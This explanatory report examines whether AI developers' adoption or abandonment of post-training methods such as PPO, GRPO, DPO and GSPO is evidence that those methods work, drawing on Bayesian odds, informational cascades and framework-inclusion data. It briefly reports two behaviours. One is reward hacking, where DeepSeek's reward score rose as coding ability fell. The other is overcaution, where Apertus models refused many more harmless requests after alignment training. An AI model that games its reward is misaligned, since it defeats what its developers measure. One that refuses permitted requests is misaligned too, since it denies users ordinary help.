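# What AI developers' reports of adopting or dropping a training method show about whether it works

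## What do developers report about their training methods, and how can a report be evidence?

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions or a reasoner that works through hard problems. In this phase, the model imitates good answers, learns from preferences between answers, and goes through reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

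Developers can choose among many post-training methods, but they mostly don't disclose their choices. They sometimes state which methods they used, and occasionally which ones they tried and dropped. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a fully open family of post-trained models, describes data and recipes as both the most important part of post-training and the least transparent.

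Outsiders have to choose training methods too, so they read what reports they can find. They tend to conclude that a method works if the maker of a strong model adopted it, and that it fails if a well-known laboratory abandoned it. Here, adopting a method means using it to train a released model, and abandoning one means either ceasing to use it or trying it and deciding against it. Either inference could be sound or nearly worthless, depending largely on what else could have led the developer to the same choice.

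### The methods

The usual sequence goes back to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Its developers first trained it on answers written by human labelers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Labelers then ranked answers from the model, and the developers used the rankings to train a reward model to score answers. The language model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the language model towards answers that scored well. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and makes answers that score above the prediction more likely.

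Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model, so it takes less compute, and compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes, an answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 answers to each question. Suppose four of the 16 are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training pushes the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones.

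Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Developers usually collect the pairs in advance, but in online DPO the model generates new answers during training and a judge picks the pairs from those.

Rejection sampling is simpler still. The developer generates several answers, keeps the best-scored ones and trains the model on them. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates text and learns to match the probabilities that one or more teacher models assign to it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats most of these methods as stages that a developer can combine. Two other techniques come up often in accounts of reasoning models. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, not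 just the final answer. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores branching continuations and uses estimated values to choose which to extend.

Any training signal can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. DeepSeek's researchers saw this when they trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on programming contest problems fell. For mathematics and code, they instead used rules, such as matching the final answer or running test cases. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage.

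Few developers write all of this from scratch. Training frameworks such as TRL and verl are shared open-source software that implements the common methods.

### Where developers disclose methods, and in what form

Technical reports give the most detail, and the fullest come with code and data that let an outsider check what the developer ran. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents two models from a Swiss public consortium and is released with the weights, training code, data and checkpoints between stages. Blog posts and interviews can also reveal a method, but they often mention it without describing an experiment.

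System cards, which developers publish alongside a release to describe its safety and capabilities, contain much less detail about training methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, yet its section on the training process covers post-training in one sentence. The summary required by European Union law is a newer kind of document and concerns data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, covers the types and quantities of material used in training.

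In these documents, a developer can treat a given method in one of five ways. It can report that it used the method, with or without an ablation (an experiment that removes or swaps one component and holds the rest of the training fixed). It can report that it tried the method and dropped it, with or without data. Or it can leave the method unmentioned.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with GRPO and then merged them by on-policy distillation, which replaced the previous generation's mixed reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek also replaced conventional reward models, which output a single number, with evaluations that the model itself writes against a rubric. The report claims advantages for both changes, but its account of the pipeline gives no figures comparing the new methods with the old ones, so readers have to take the benefit on trust.

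An ablation, which compares training with and without a method, gives readers something to check. DeepSeek's researchers report in *DeepSeek-R1* that their reasoning model mixed languages in its working, so they added a reward for keeping to one. To test the reward, they trained a smaller 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency deteriorated during training without the reward but held steady with it, while mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. They kept the reward because people find the output easier to read.

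Reports that include data on a dropped method are rarer, and they can be surprising. In the last training stage of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, a judge model reads a response alongside the project's published charter of values and writes feedback, and Apertus then learns to answer as it would have with that feedback in view. Xu and colleagues tried two judges, Apertus itself and an outside model from the Qwen family. Using Apertus as its own judge produced better alignment with the charter, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% for the Qwen judge, but it lowered mathematics performance by roughly 3%, and the team dropped it. Someone who knew only that the team had adopted the Qwen judge would probably have guessed that it produced better alignment.

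The same team left this stage out of its larger, 70-billion-parameter model because early runs made the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the problem to a mismatched setting in the tokenizer, which splits text into units. After they fixed it, training was stable and produced a modest 2.4% gain in charter alignment. Dropping the stage was reasonable on the evidence at the time, but the setting error had made that evidence misleading.

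Lambert and colleagues devote a section to methods they left out of their recipe. They tried rejection sampling and judged the gains minimal for the computation it took, but they do not report the size of the gains. They report training with online DPO for 200,000 episodes on mathematics problems, with little or no improvement on one mathematics benchmark and a decline on another, but again give no scores. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 report also gives reasons for dropping process reward models and tree search, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes those reasons.

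Finally, developers sometimes leave out details of their training methods, some more than others. Anthropic writes only that its model "underwent substantial post-training and fine-tuning", and mentions in the next section that crowd workers help with preference selection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more specific, and its section on training credits reinforcement learning with teaching the company's models to reason. It does not name the algorithm, which could be PPO, GRPO or something unpublished.

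### Four things "it works" can mean

Arguments about whether a method works often run together claims that need different evidence.

| Meaning of "it works" | What would show it | What adoption alone supports |
|---|---|---|
| It improves on doing nothing | The same pipeline with and without the method | Something, if the developer checks each stage before keeping it |
| It beats a named alternative at equal cost | Both methods from the same starting model, with the same budget and equally careful tuning | Little, unless the developer ran that comparison |
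| It paid off in one pipeline | Results from that pipeline | The most, since the developer kept the method and released the model |
| It produces the intended behaviour without harmful side effects | Tests of the behaviour and of whatever else the method might disturb | Very little, since a developer can miss side effects or accept them |

For someone choosing between methods, effectiveness means how much better a stated outcome is with one method than with a named alternative that uses the same resources. Comparing a method with no extra training is a weak test, because an extra stage of training also adds computation and data. For the largest InstructGPT models, *Large Language Models* (2026) cites figures of 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for PPO, about twelve times as much, and even these figures are incomplete. If the PPO model is better, a sceptic can fairly ask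 what another method would have achieved with that much computation.

A method that helps in one pipeline may not help in another, as reports on online DPO show. The Tülu 3 team dropped it in 2024 after scores fell on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Two years later the Apertus team (Xu and colleagues) made it the main preference stage of their 8-billion-parameter model, and the MATH score rose from 39.7% to 44.6%. These results do not contradict each other, because the setups differed. The Tülu 3 team started from a model that had already been through DPO and took feedback from a trained reward model, whereas the Apertus team started from a reinforcement learning checkpoint and used a general-purpose language model as judge. Neither result settles whether online DPO is a good method in general, and perhaps no result could, because its effect seems to depend on the rest of the pipeline.

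Side effects are the hardest thing to infer from a developer's decision to adopt a method. DeepSeek's language reward had the effect its designers wanted but slightly reduced coding ability, which they knew and accepted. The alignment stages in Apertus 1.5 raised safety scores but also made both models refuse far more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The consortium released the models anyway, but a user who cares about needless refusals would reasonably count the increase as a failure.

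### From a report to a probability

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a report should move a reader. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the report does not change the odds.

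The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose one in five new methods outperforms the established method when given the same resources. The prior probability that a new method is better is then 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a given developer adopts 10% of the methods that are better and 2% of those that are not. Adoption is then five times as likely when a method is better, so the posterior odds that an adopted method is better are 1/4 × 5, or 5 to 4, which is a probability of about 56%.

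In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new methods, 200 are better than their rivals. The developer adopts 20 of those and 16 of the other 800, so 20 of its 36 adopted methods, or 56%, are better than their rivals.

Suppose convenience also drives adoption. Some methods are easy to run or are already in the developer's training framework, and this raises the adoption rate from 2% to 6% among the methods that are no better. The developer still adopts 20 of the better methods but now adopts 48 of the others. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.7, and the posterior falls to about 29%, not far above the reader's prior.

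| | Adopts if better | Adopts if not better | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on merit | 10% | 2% | 5 | 56% |
| Convenience also counts | 10% | 6% | 1.7 | 29% |

The developer in the second row adopts as many good methods as before. The only change is how often it adopts methods that have no advantage, which a reader can't learn by looking only at successful models. A high adoption rate does not by itself make adoption strong evidence. A developer that adopts 50% of better methods and 30% of the rest has the same weak ratio as one that adopts 10% and 6%.

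The ratio also depends on the claim. A developer may be many times more likely to adopt a method if it is workable in their pipeline than if it isn't, since an unworkable method would have made the training run fail. But for the claim that the method beats its rival at equal cost, the ratio may be close to 1.

Several reports add up only if they are separate evidence. If two developers reach the decision independently and on merit, each report multiplies the odds that the method works by 5, which raises odds of 1/4 to 25/4, a probability of about 86%. If the second developer copied the first, its report adds almost nothing. When a developer publishes an ablation, readers can evaluate the experiment itself, so the developer's later use of the method matters much less.

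### The bundle problem

A released model is the product of many choices made together, although this report has so far treated each method as if a developer chose it on its own. DeepSeek's V4 pipeline starts with a newly pretrained model and includes specialist training, GRPO, separate length penalties for different reasoning modes, rubric-based evaluation, distillation from more than ten teachers and training at reduced numerical precision. If V4 is good, that alone doesn't show which of these helped.

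Suppose a developer made twenty choices, each of which it could have left out. There are 2^20 possible combinations, a little over a million, and the release shows the result of one. An overall gain of six points could come from twenty small contributions, or from one choice that added ten points, one that removed four and eighteen that did nothing. Comparing the new model with its predecessor cannot distinguish these explanations if the two models differ in many ways. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and credits changes ranging from what went into the pretraining data to how reinforcement learning was graded. OpenAI may know how much each change contributed, but an outsider cannot work it out from the difference between the two models.

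Some successful training recipes include harmful or useless choices. Xu and colleagues evaluated their models after every stage, which shows what each stage contributed. The 70-billion-parameter model's average over 37 development benchmarks rose from 52.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 61.2% at the end, but some stages lowered individual scores. Reinforcement learning lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.1 points. The preference stage more than made up for that but lowered the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, by 8.5 points. In the smaller model, the final charter stage raised the development average by 0.2 points but lowered the average by 0.9 points on six held-out benchmarks, which the team had not consulted when choosing between versions.

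Stage-by-stage figures of this kind are the best remedy available, and a few open projects now publish them as a matter of course. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), for instance, reports ablations for supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation on one 8-billion-parameter base model. But the figures need care, because what a stage adds depends on what came before it. On IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions, the smaller Apertus model scored 80.2% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning alone took it to 85.8%, a gain of 5.6 points, and online DPO alone took it to 86.1%, a gain of 5.9. If the gains simply added up, the two together would reach 91.7%. They reached 89.6%. So online DPO is worth 5.9 points or 3.8, depending on whether reinforcement learning has already happened. (The stand-alone run also sampled eight answers per prompt rather than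 twelve, so even this comparison is not perfectly clean.)

An ablation can also make training data look more broadly useful than it is. When Lambert and colleagues removed one set of synthetic data from their fine-tuning mix, the IFEval score dropped from 72.8% to 53.6%. On a new test with the same structure but different instructions, removing the data barely changed the score, from 17.6% to 18.0%. The data had helped the model follow the particular instructions in the benchmark, but much less, if at all, with following instructions in general.

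Results from small models also don't always hold for large ones. Developers tend to run ablations on small models, as DeepSeek did with its language reward, because large runs are expensive, and then apply the conclusions to large models. The Apertus team found that online DPO alone worked well for their 8-billion-parameter model but gave short, brittle answers at 70 billion, so they had to run a round of ordinary DPO first on the larger model.

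Without ablations, a reader can judge a training choice only by the quality of the finished model. The strength of that evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a model this good if the choice helped, divided by the probability if it did nothing. With nineteen other choices that could explain the result, the ratio for any one choice will usually be close to 1.

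## Why might a developer adopt a method that is no better?

A developer can have good reasons to adopt a method that doesn't produce a better model than the alternative. The method may cost less to run or already be built into a training framework. The developer may also be copying others, which limits it to methods they have published. All of these make developers more likely to adopt methods that don't produce better models.

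### Cost

GRPO is the best-documented case, because DeepSeek has published both its reasons for choosing the algorithm and a comparison with PPO. In symbols, the advantage that GRPO gives answer i, whose reward is rᵢ, is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers an easy question eight times and gets seven right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. On a hard question with only one right answer in eight, the right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. A right answer counts seven times as much on the hard question, although the reward is the same. The group mean is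 the baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does on that question. If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

PPO gets its baseline from the value model instead. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 report that *Nature* published in 2025, describes two drawbacks. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so PPO trains two large networks where GRPO trains one. The value model also has to predict the final reward from a half-written answer, which is hard because a reasoning model often goes back and revises what it wrote, so the first half may be a poor guide to how the answer ends.

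The researchers compared PPO and GRPO on the MATH benchmark with a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a PPO setting called λ was 0.95, but came close to GRPO when λ was 1.0.

λ may have mattered so much because it controls how much PPO relies on the reward an answer actually earned rather than on the value model's predictions along the way. At λ = 1.0, PPO compares the actual reward with the value model's prediction. At 0.95, the weight on the actual reward shrinks by 5% for every token between the current position and the end. A hundred tokens from the end, that weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the value model's predictions make up the rest. Reasoning models write answers thousands of tokens long, so for most of an answer PPO would be learning almost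 entirely from a value model that predicts badly.

DeepSeek concluded that GRPO was "a more practical alternative", especially for large models and limited resources. This is a claim about resources and effort, and the experiment gives little support to a stronger one. GRPO clearly beat PPO only when PPO's settings were poorly chosen, and the experiment covered one task with a model about a fortieth the size of R1. Someone who knew only that DeepSeek had trained R1 with GRPO might have wrongly assumed that its tests showed a clearer advantage over PPO.

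If GRPO matches PPO step for step and each step costs less, a team with a fixed budget can run more steps and may end up with a better model. But part of DeepSeek's case for GRPO is that PPO takes a lot of tuning, and it now takes less because readers of the supplement know to try λ = 1.0 first. GRPO needs tuning too. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a new algorithm from Alibaba's Qwen team with GRPO. They report carefully tuning GRPO's clipping range, which limits how far one update can move the model, to make the comparison fair.

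### Convenience

According to DeepSeek, most open-source implementations of PPO set λ to 0.95 by default. A team that ran both algorithms with their default settings could therefore have found that GRPO performed much better and adopted it, sincerely believing it was the better method. Shared software also affects which methods developers try. They can try a method that their framework includes by changing a setting, but otherwise someone has to write and debug the code.

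*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) measured how often a new method gets this head start. Pan collected 6,939 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, dating from January 2025 to June 2026, and classified them by title and abstract. Of these, 1,598 proposed a general training method rather than one for a single task or field. Pan then traced every recorded code change in seven open-source frameworks (verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL), and counted a method as included once an implementation reached the framework's main branch, the official current version of its code.

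Frameworks included only 37 of the 1,598 methods, or 2.3%. The number of new general methods rose from 72 to 386 a quarter over five quarters, while the number that a framework included within 180 days stayed between five and seven.

Pan compared the 31 papers from 2025 that a framework had included with 150 others, drawn at random from the same quarters, to find out what set the included papers apart. The readers who coded the papers read the first version of each and did not know which ones had been included.

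| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing training objective | 29% | 9% |
| Adds a training stage or a model | 26% | 53% |
| Trained a model of 30 billion parameters or more | 41% | 10% |
| Has an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Responds to a training failure that someone had observed | 84% | 70% |
| Links to training code | 44% | 44% |

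The first two rows fit the idea that convenience affects adoption. A user can switch on a changed coefficient with one or two fields in a configuration file, whereas an extra stage or model has to be run and paid for. Scaling Pan's sample up to all 769 general methods from 2025 gives inclusion rates of roughly 12% for methods that change a coefficient and 2% for methods that add a stage or a model. If merit alone determined inclusion, the small changes would have to be at least six times as likely to be good. They may be better on average, since a change to one term has less to go wrong in another developer's pipeline. A sixfold difference is a lot for that to explain, but the estimate rests on only 17 included papers.

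The convenience seems to be mostly for the user. Changing a coefficient took a median of 88 lines of code, about the same as the 80 for adding a term to the objective, while changing the pipeline took 141. Releasing code made no visible difference to whether a method was adopted.

The gap in model size is harder to interpret. An experiment on a large model is better evidence than one on a small model, because results from small models often fail to carry over to large ones. Most of the widely included methods also address failures that appear in long or large runs, such as instability in mixture-of-experts models, which a team that trains only small models may never encounter. So the maintainers may have picked the methods with the best evidence. But training a 30-billion-parameter model is expensive, and authors who can afford it tend to have other advantages, such as a well-known employer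 and engineers who can write the code.

Pan's checks rule out the simplest kind of favouritism. Leaving out every paper from a company that maintains one of the frameworks, 6 of 19 included papers had trained a large model, compared with 9 of 119 others. Among papers with an industry author, the figures were 10 of 25 and 11 of 90. Neither check controls for money, because a start-up and a technology giant both count as industry. Pan also did not measure how well the methods work, and showing whether the included ones are better would take a side-by-side test of included and excluded methods at the same scale. The gap is therefore decent evidence that included methods can work in a large training run, but much weaker evidence that they beat the alternatives.

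Pan also warns that a framework can include a method that nobody uses. Only one of the 1,598 general methods is an unconditional default, active unless the user turns it off. Inclusion in a framework also doesn't show that a developer used the method to train a released model. Maintainers did not always require proof of a gain before merging a proposal, since contributors showed training results in only 26 of the 88 merged proposals that Pan examined.

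### Fashion

GRPO took almost a year to reach a framework. DeepSeek published it on 5 February 2024, and Pan dates the first implementation to 20 January 2025. Frameworks were not slow in general. One added RLOO, a similar algorithm that also compares several answers to the same prompt, 90 days after its publication in February 2024. The big change for GRPO in January 2025 was that it gained a famous user when DeepSeek released R1. That release was also on 20 January, so someone had almost certainly begun writing the GRPO code before it, and R1's success probably wasn't the reason they started.

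Copying happens, and it can mislead even careful people. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave the standard model. People choose in turn between two options. Each person has some private information about which is better and can see what earlier people chose, but not what they knew. An informational cascade begins when a person does best to follow the earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests.

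Suppose developers choose, one after another, between methods A and B. A is better, but neither looks more promising at the start. Each developer runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, and follows its own test if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first developer follows its own test, so the second can infer what that test showed. If the second developer's test agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is tied and it follows its own test. When the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third developer is in the same position as the first. When they match, the third developer copies them even if its own test disagrees, because the evidence is then two to one against its test. The fourth developer realizes that the third would have copied regardless, so it learns nothing from that choice. This leaves it in the same position as the third,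 so it copies too, as does every developer after it.

The first two tests are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree and the process restarts. One in five cascades therefore leads developers to the worse method, since 1/9 ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5. After ten developers have chosen, there is a 98% chance that a cascade has begun.

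In such a cascade, a hundred adoptions provide only as much evidence as two tests. Each test has a likelihood ratio of 2, so two of them turn even odds into 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If all hundred developers had published their test results, the majority would have pointed to the worse method less than once in a thousand times.

Bikhchandani and colleagues instead settle ties with a coin flip. This makes errors more common, because a choice made by coin flip looks to later developers like one based on a test.

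| Accuracy of each private test | Cascades that settle on the worse option, if ties go to one's own test | The same, if a coin settles ties |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 37% |
| 67% | 20% | 29% |
| 80% | 6% | 14% |
| 90% | 1% | 6% |

Cascades are also fragile. They rest on so little information that a single published ablation can break up a consensus of any size. Suppose everyone is copying A and somebody publishes one more test, no more accurate than the rest, that favours B. The odds on A fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If the next developer's own test also favours B, the odds become even, and that developer chooses B.

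The model fits real developers only loosely, because their tests differ in quality, a method's value varies between pipelines, and some developers publish their results. The table suggests that well-equipped laboratories with accurate tests should rarely start a bad cascade. The risk is greater among smaller teams, which can't test at scale and follow one another's choices.

Management researchers have studied the same problem in companies. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argued that research on the spread of innovations was biased in their favour because it assumed that they benefit the organizations that adopt them. This assumption made it hard to ask when organizations adopt inefficient techniques or reject efficient ones. Abrahamson did not claim that adoption is generally irrational, and thought that rational and irrational processes could operate at once. Abrahamson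 (1996) added that a fashionable management technique has to look both rational (an efficient means to an important end) and progressive (an improvement on older techniques). Most new training algorithms would meet both conditions, since the paper that introduces one usually includes a benchmark on which it beats its predecessor.

O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz (1998), in *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies Across Organizations*, examined mergers and downsizing, which firms kept adopting despite poor results. In their account, a firm may adopt a strategy because it fears that competitors will use it successfully. A strategy can also work for its first adopters and then spread to firms in different circumstances. The latter may have happened with GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in a paper on mathematical reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues used it on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts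 model, about 10% of the experts that handled a given answer changed after each update, and training did not converge properly without a workaround.

*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* distinguishes three kinds of imitation: copying what is common, copying what certain kinds of organizations do, and copying what seems to have turned out well for others. The third runs into the bundle problem, though it sounds the most sensible. A developer might adopt GRPO because R1 was a good model, but R1's success had many possible causes.

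The spread of GSPO, an algorithm that Zheng and colleagues introduced in July 2025, looks at first like a fashion. Developers usually generate a large batch of answers and then update the model several times on it. By the later updates, the model has drifted from the version that generated the answers. GRPO corrects for this one token at a time, weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If a three-token answer has ratios of 2, 0.5 and 1, GRPO uses those ratios as the token weights (before any clipping), while GSPO gives each token a weight of 1, the cube root of 2 × 0.5 × 1.

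Zheng and colleagues report that GSPO reached higher training accuracy and benchmark scores than GRPO with the same amount of computation. They also treat adoption as proof that the method works, describing its use in the latest Qwen3 models as "strongly proving the efficacy of GSPO".

Pan found that one of seven frameworks, TRL, included GSPO three days after the GSPO paper appeared. Four more had it within a week, and all seven have it now. In the same month, 43 other papers proposed general methods, but methods from only two of them reached any of the seven frameworks.

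Adoption this fast could come from a craze, or from independent decisions by people who had all seen the same announcement. The New York Fed (2015) makes this point about financial markets, where traders who act together may be reacting to public news and not to one another. The GSPO paper, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, was public news of that kind. It came from the team behind a well-known family of open models, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, lists it as the top paper of the day. The method was also easy to try. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows how to reproduce the paper's setup with a handful of configuration fields, one of which switches the ratio from single tokens to the whole sequence.

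A cascade in the strict sense requires later maintainers to watch the earlier ones and set aside their own evidence, and a few days left little time for either. The projects did follow each other's work to some extent. For example, one of the GSPO settings in TRL's documentation comes from a comment in verl's public discussion. This shows that TRL's developers learned a detail from verl, but it doesn't show why they included the method.

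Whether the maintainers copied one another or all read the same paper, they had little time that week to run a large test of their own. Their five quick inclusions therefore add little to the evidence in the paper itself.

A later experiment raised doubts about part of that evidence. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports training a Qwen3 model of the same size with and without GSPO's sequence-level weights, keeping GSPO's rule for clipping whole answers in both runs. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. The weights, which Zheng and colleagues had presented as central to the algorithm, may therefore contribute little, and most of GSPO's benefit may come from the clipping. The experiment tested only one component on one mathematics dataset, so GSPO as a whole may still beat GRPO. But the frameworks had added all of GSPO before anyone outside the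 team that developed it knew which part mattered.

### Secrecy, and the cost of failed runs

The methods discussed so far are all public, and the number of developers that adopt a method depends partly on how many know about it. Suppose one laboratory finds a method that adds five points to its benchmark scores and keeps it secret, while another publishes a method that adds two. Twenty other developers can adopt only the published method. If they all do, an outsider would count 21 users of the weaker method and none of the stronger one.

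Private methods are not necessarily better than public ones. The unnamed algorithm behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could be better than GRPO, or it could be GRPO itself. GRPO's popularity elsewhere doesn't show which, because developers with no better public option would have adopted GRPO whatever OpenAI was using.

Publishing a method can also make it more practical to use without improving the algorithm. Once several frameworks include it, other people fix its bugs and work out good settings, and new recruits already know how to use it. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat benefits that grow with the number of users as a separate cause of conformity, and note that they can eliminate a better technology. A lead gained this way becomes more secure as more people adopt the method, whereas a cascade can collapse when new evidence arrives. A small team may be right to choose GRPO over a slightly better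 algorithm that has no software support, and its choice would then be weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

However, developers pay for their failed runs, so they have a strong reason to choose well. Zheng and colleagues describe GRPO runs that collapsed, often irreversibly. Going back to an earlier checkpoint, retuning the settings and switching the training questions did not fix the problem. A developer that has lost a large run this way is unlikely to pick its next algorithm just because others are using it.

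That argument is persuasive about methods that fail, but weaker about methods that are only slightly worse than the alternative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a rival method is better, and that switching to a better method would be worth 10% of the cost of a training run. Finding out is then worth at most 2% of that cost. A careful comparison at a useful scale could easily cost 5%, so the developer has a financial incentive to skip it and keep its current method, even though the rival may be better.

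Before GSPO, the Qwen team made GRPO work on mixture-of-experts models with a technique called Routing Replay, which records the experts that handled each token and reuses them when computing the ratios. Training converged, but the technique used extra memory and communication and, in the team's view, could limit the model's capacity. An outsider who learned at that time that Qwen was training with GRPO could fairly have inferred that the team had got it to work, but the same team now calls GRPO's objective "ill-posed".

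## Do adopted methods win when compared under equal conditions?

Careful comparisons are expensive, but several teams have published them. In these tests, the methods developers had adopted usually worked but didn't beat the alternatives as often. Some won or lost depending on the model, the training data or a single setting.

### Meta's changing choice

Meta has described the post-training of several generations of its Llama models, and its choice of methods kept changing.

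*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a Meta chat model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version, then added proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the paper calls "the standard in RLHF literature". Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt from a fixed model, while PPO draws one answer from a model that keeps changing. On the 70-billion-parameter model, a PPO run took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or between 18 and 37 hours. Because Meta added PPO to rejection sampling instead of replacing it, its choice is weak evidence about which method was better.

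Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 (Meta, 2024). Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* lists the methods behind the first chat models as supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Only DPO was new since Llama 2. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, an article in a newsletter about language models, attributes most of the improvement to cleaner data rather than training methods. A reader who knew only that the model was better and that DPO was new might easily have credited DPO for the improvement.

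By July, when Meta released Llama 3.1, it had dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tried PPO, but that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. Meta also wanted to keep the process simple, and considered reinforcement learning algorithms "less stable and harder to scale". If DPO performed better with less compute, it beat PPO at equal compute, which is the strongest claim a developer could make for a method. But the paper gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't describe how Meta tuned PPO.

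Meta also changed DPO, so a team that adopted standard DPO would have been using a different method. Meta trained in six rounds, collecting new preference data each time and using mainly the latest batches, so that the answers in the data resembled what the current model would write. They excluded formatting tokens from the loss, because including them sometimes made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. They also added a second loss term that rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability.

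Meta brought reinforcement learning back with Llama 4, released on 5 April 2025 (Interconnects, *Llama 4*, 2025). The company's announcement, quoted in a set of technical notes titled *llama 4*, described a new sequence of light supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public material, describes the same three stages. Meta's explanation was that "SFT and DPO can over-constrain the model".

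The two reports were published less than nine months apart, but they don't necessarily conflict. A model that imitation and DPO have made very predictable generates similar answers each time, which leaves reinforcement learning with few differences to learn from. That would be a serious drawback in the Llama 4 pipeline, but not in the Llama 3.1 pipeline, which had no reinforcement learning stage afterwards. Meta may have chosen correctly each time, but anyone who read its choices as judgments of DPO in general would have had to change their mind within a year.

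### DPO against PPO

In 2024, while Meta was dropping PPO, two academic teams compared it with DPO directly. Both found that PPO was better.

Shusheng Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the two methods on tasks ranging from dialogue to competitive programming, and PPO did better on all of them. They attributed PPO's weak results in earlier academic work largely to how people had run it. PPO benefited most from normalizing advantages, using large batches, and gradually updating the reference model, the copy that PPO penalizes the trained model for drifting away from. In their most striking result, a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of problems in a set of programming contests, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an older system from DeepMind. That comparison doesn't show how PPO performs relative to DPO.

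They also argued that DPO's loss has a built-in weakness. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the training data contains only the judgement that A is better than B. DPO's loss depends on how much more likely A is than B, relative to the starting model. One model gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. Another gives A 9%, B 1% and C 90%. A is nine times as likely as B in both, so DPO's loss is the same for both, although the second model nearly always gives an answer that nobody has judged. PPO generates answers during training, so it would soon produce C, and the reward model would score it. This helps only if the reward model scores C correctly. Meta's extra loss term for Llama 3.1 counteracts the weakness in DPO, because it would penalize the second model for making A so unlikely.

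In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues (2024) used each method to train the same 13-billion-parameter starting model on the same preference data. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points.

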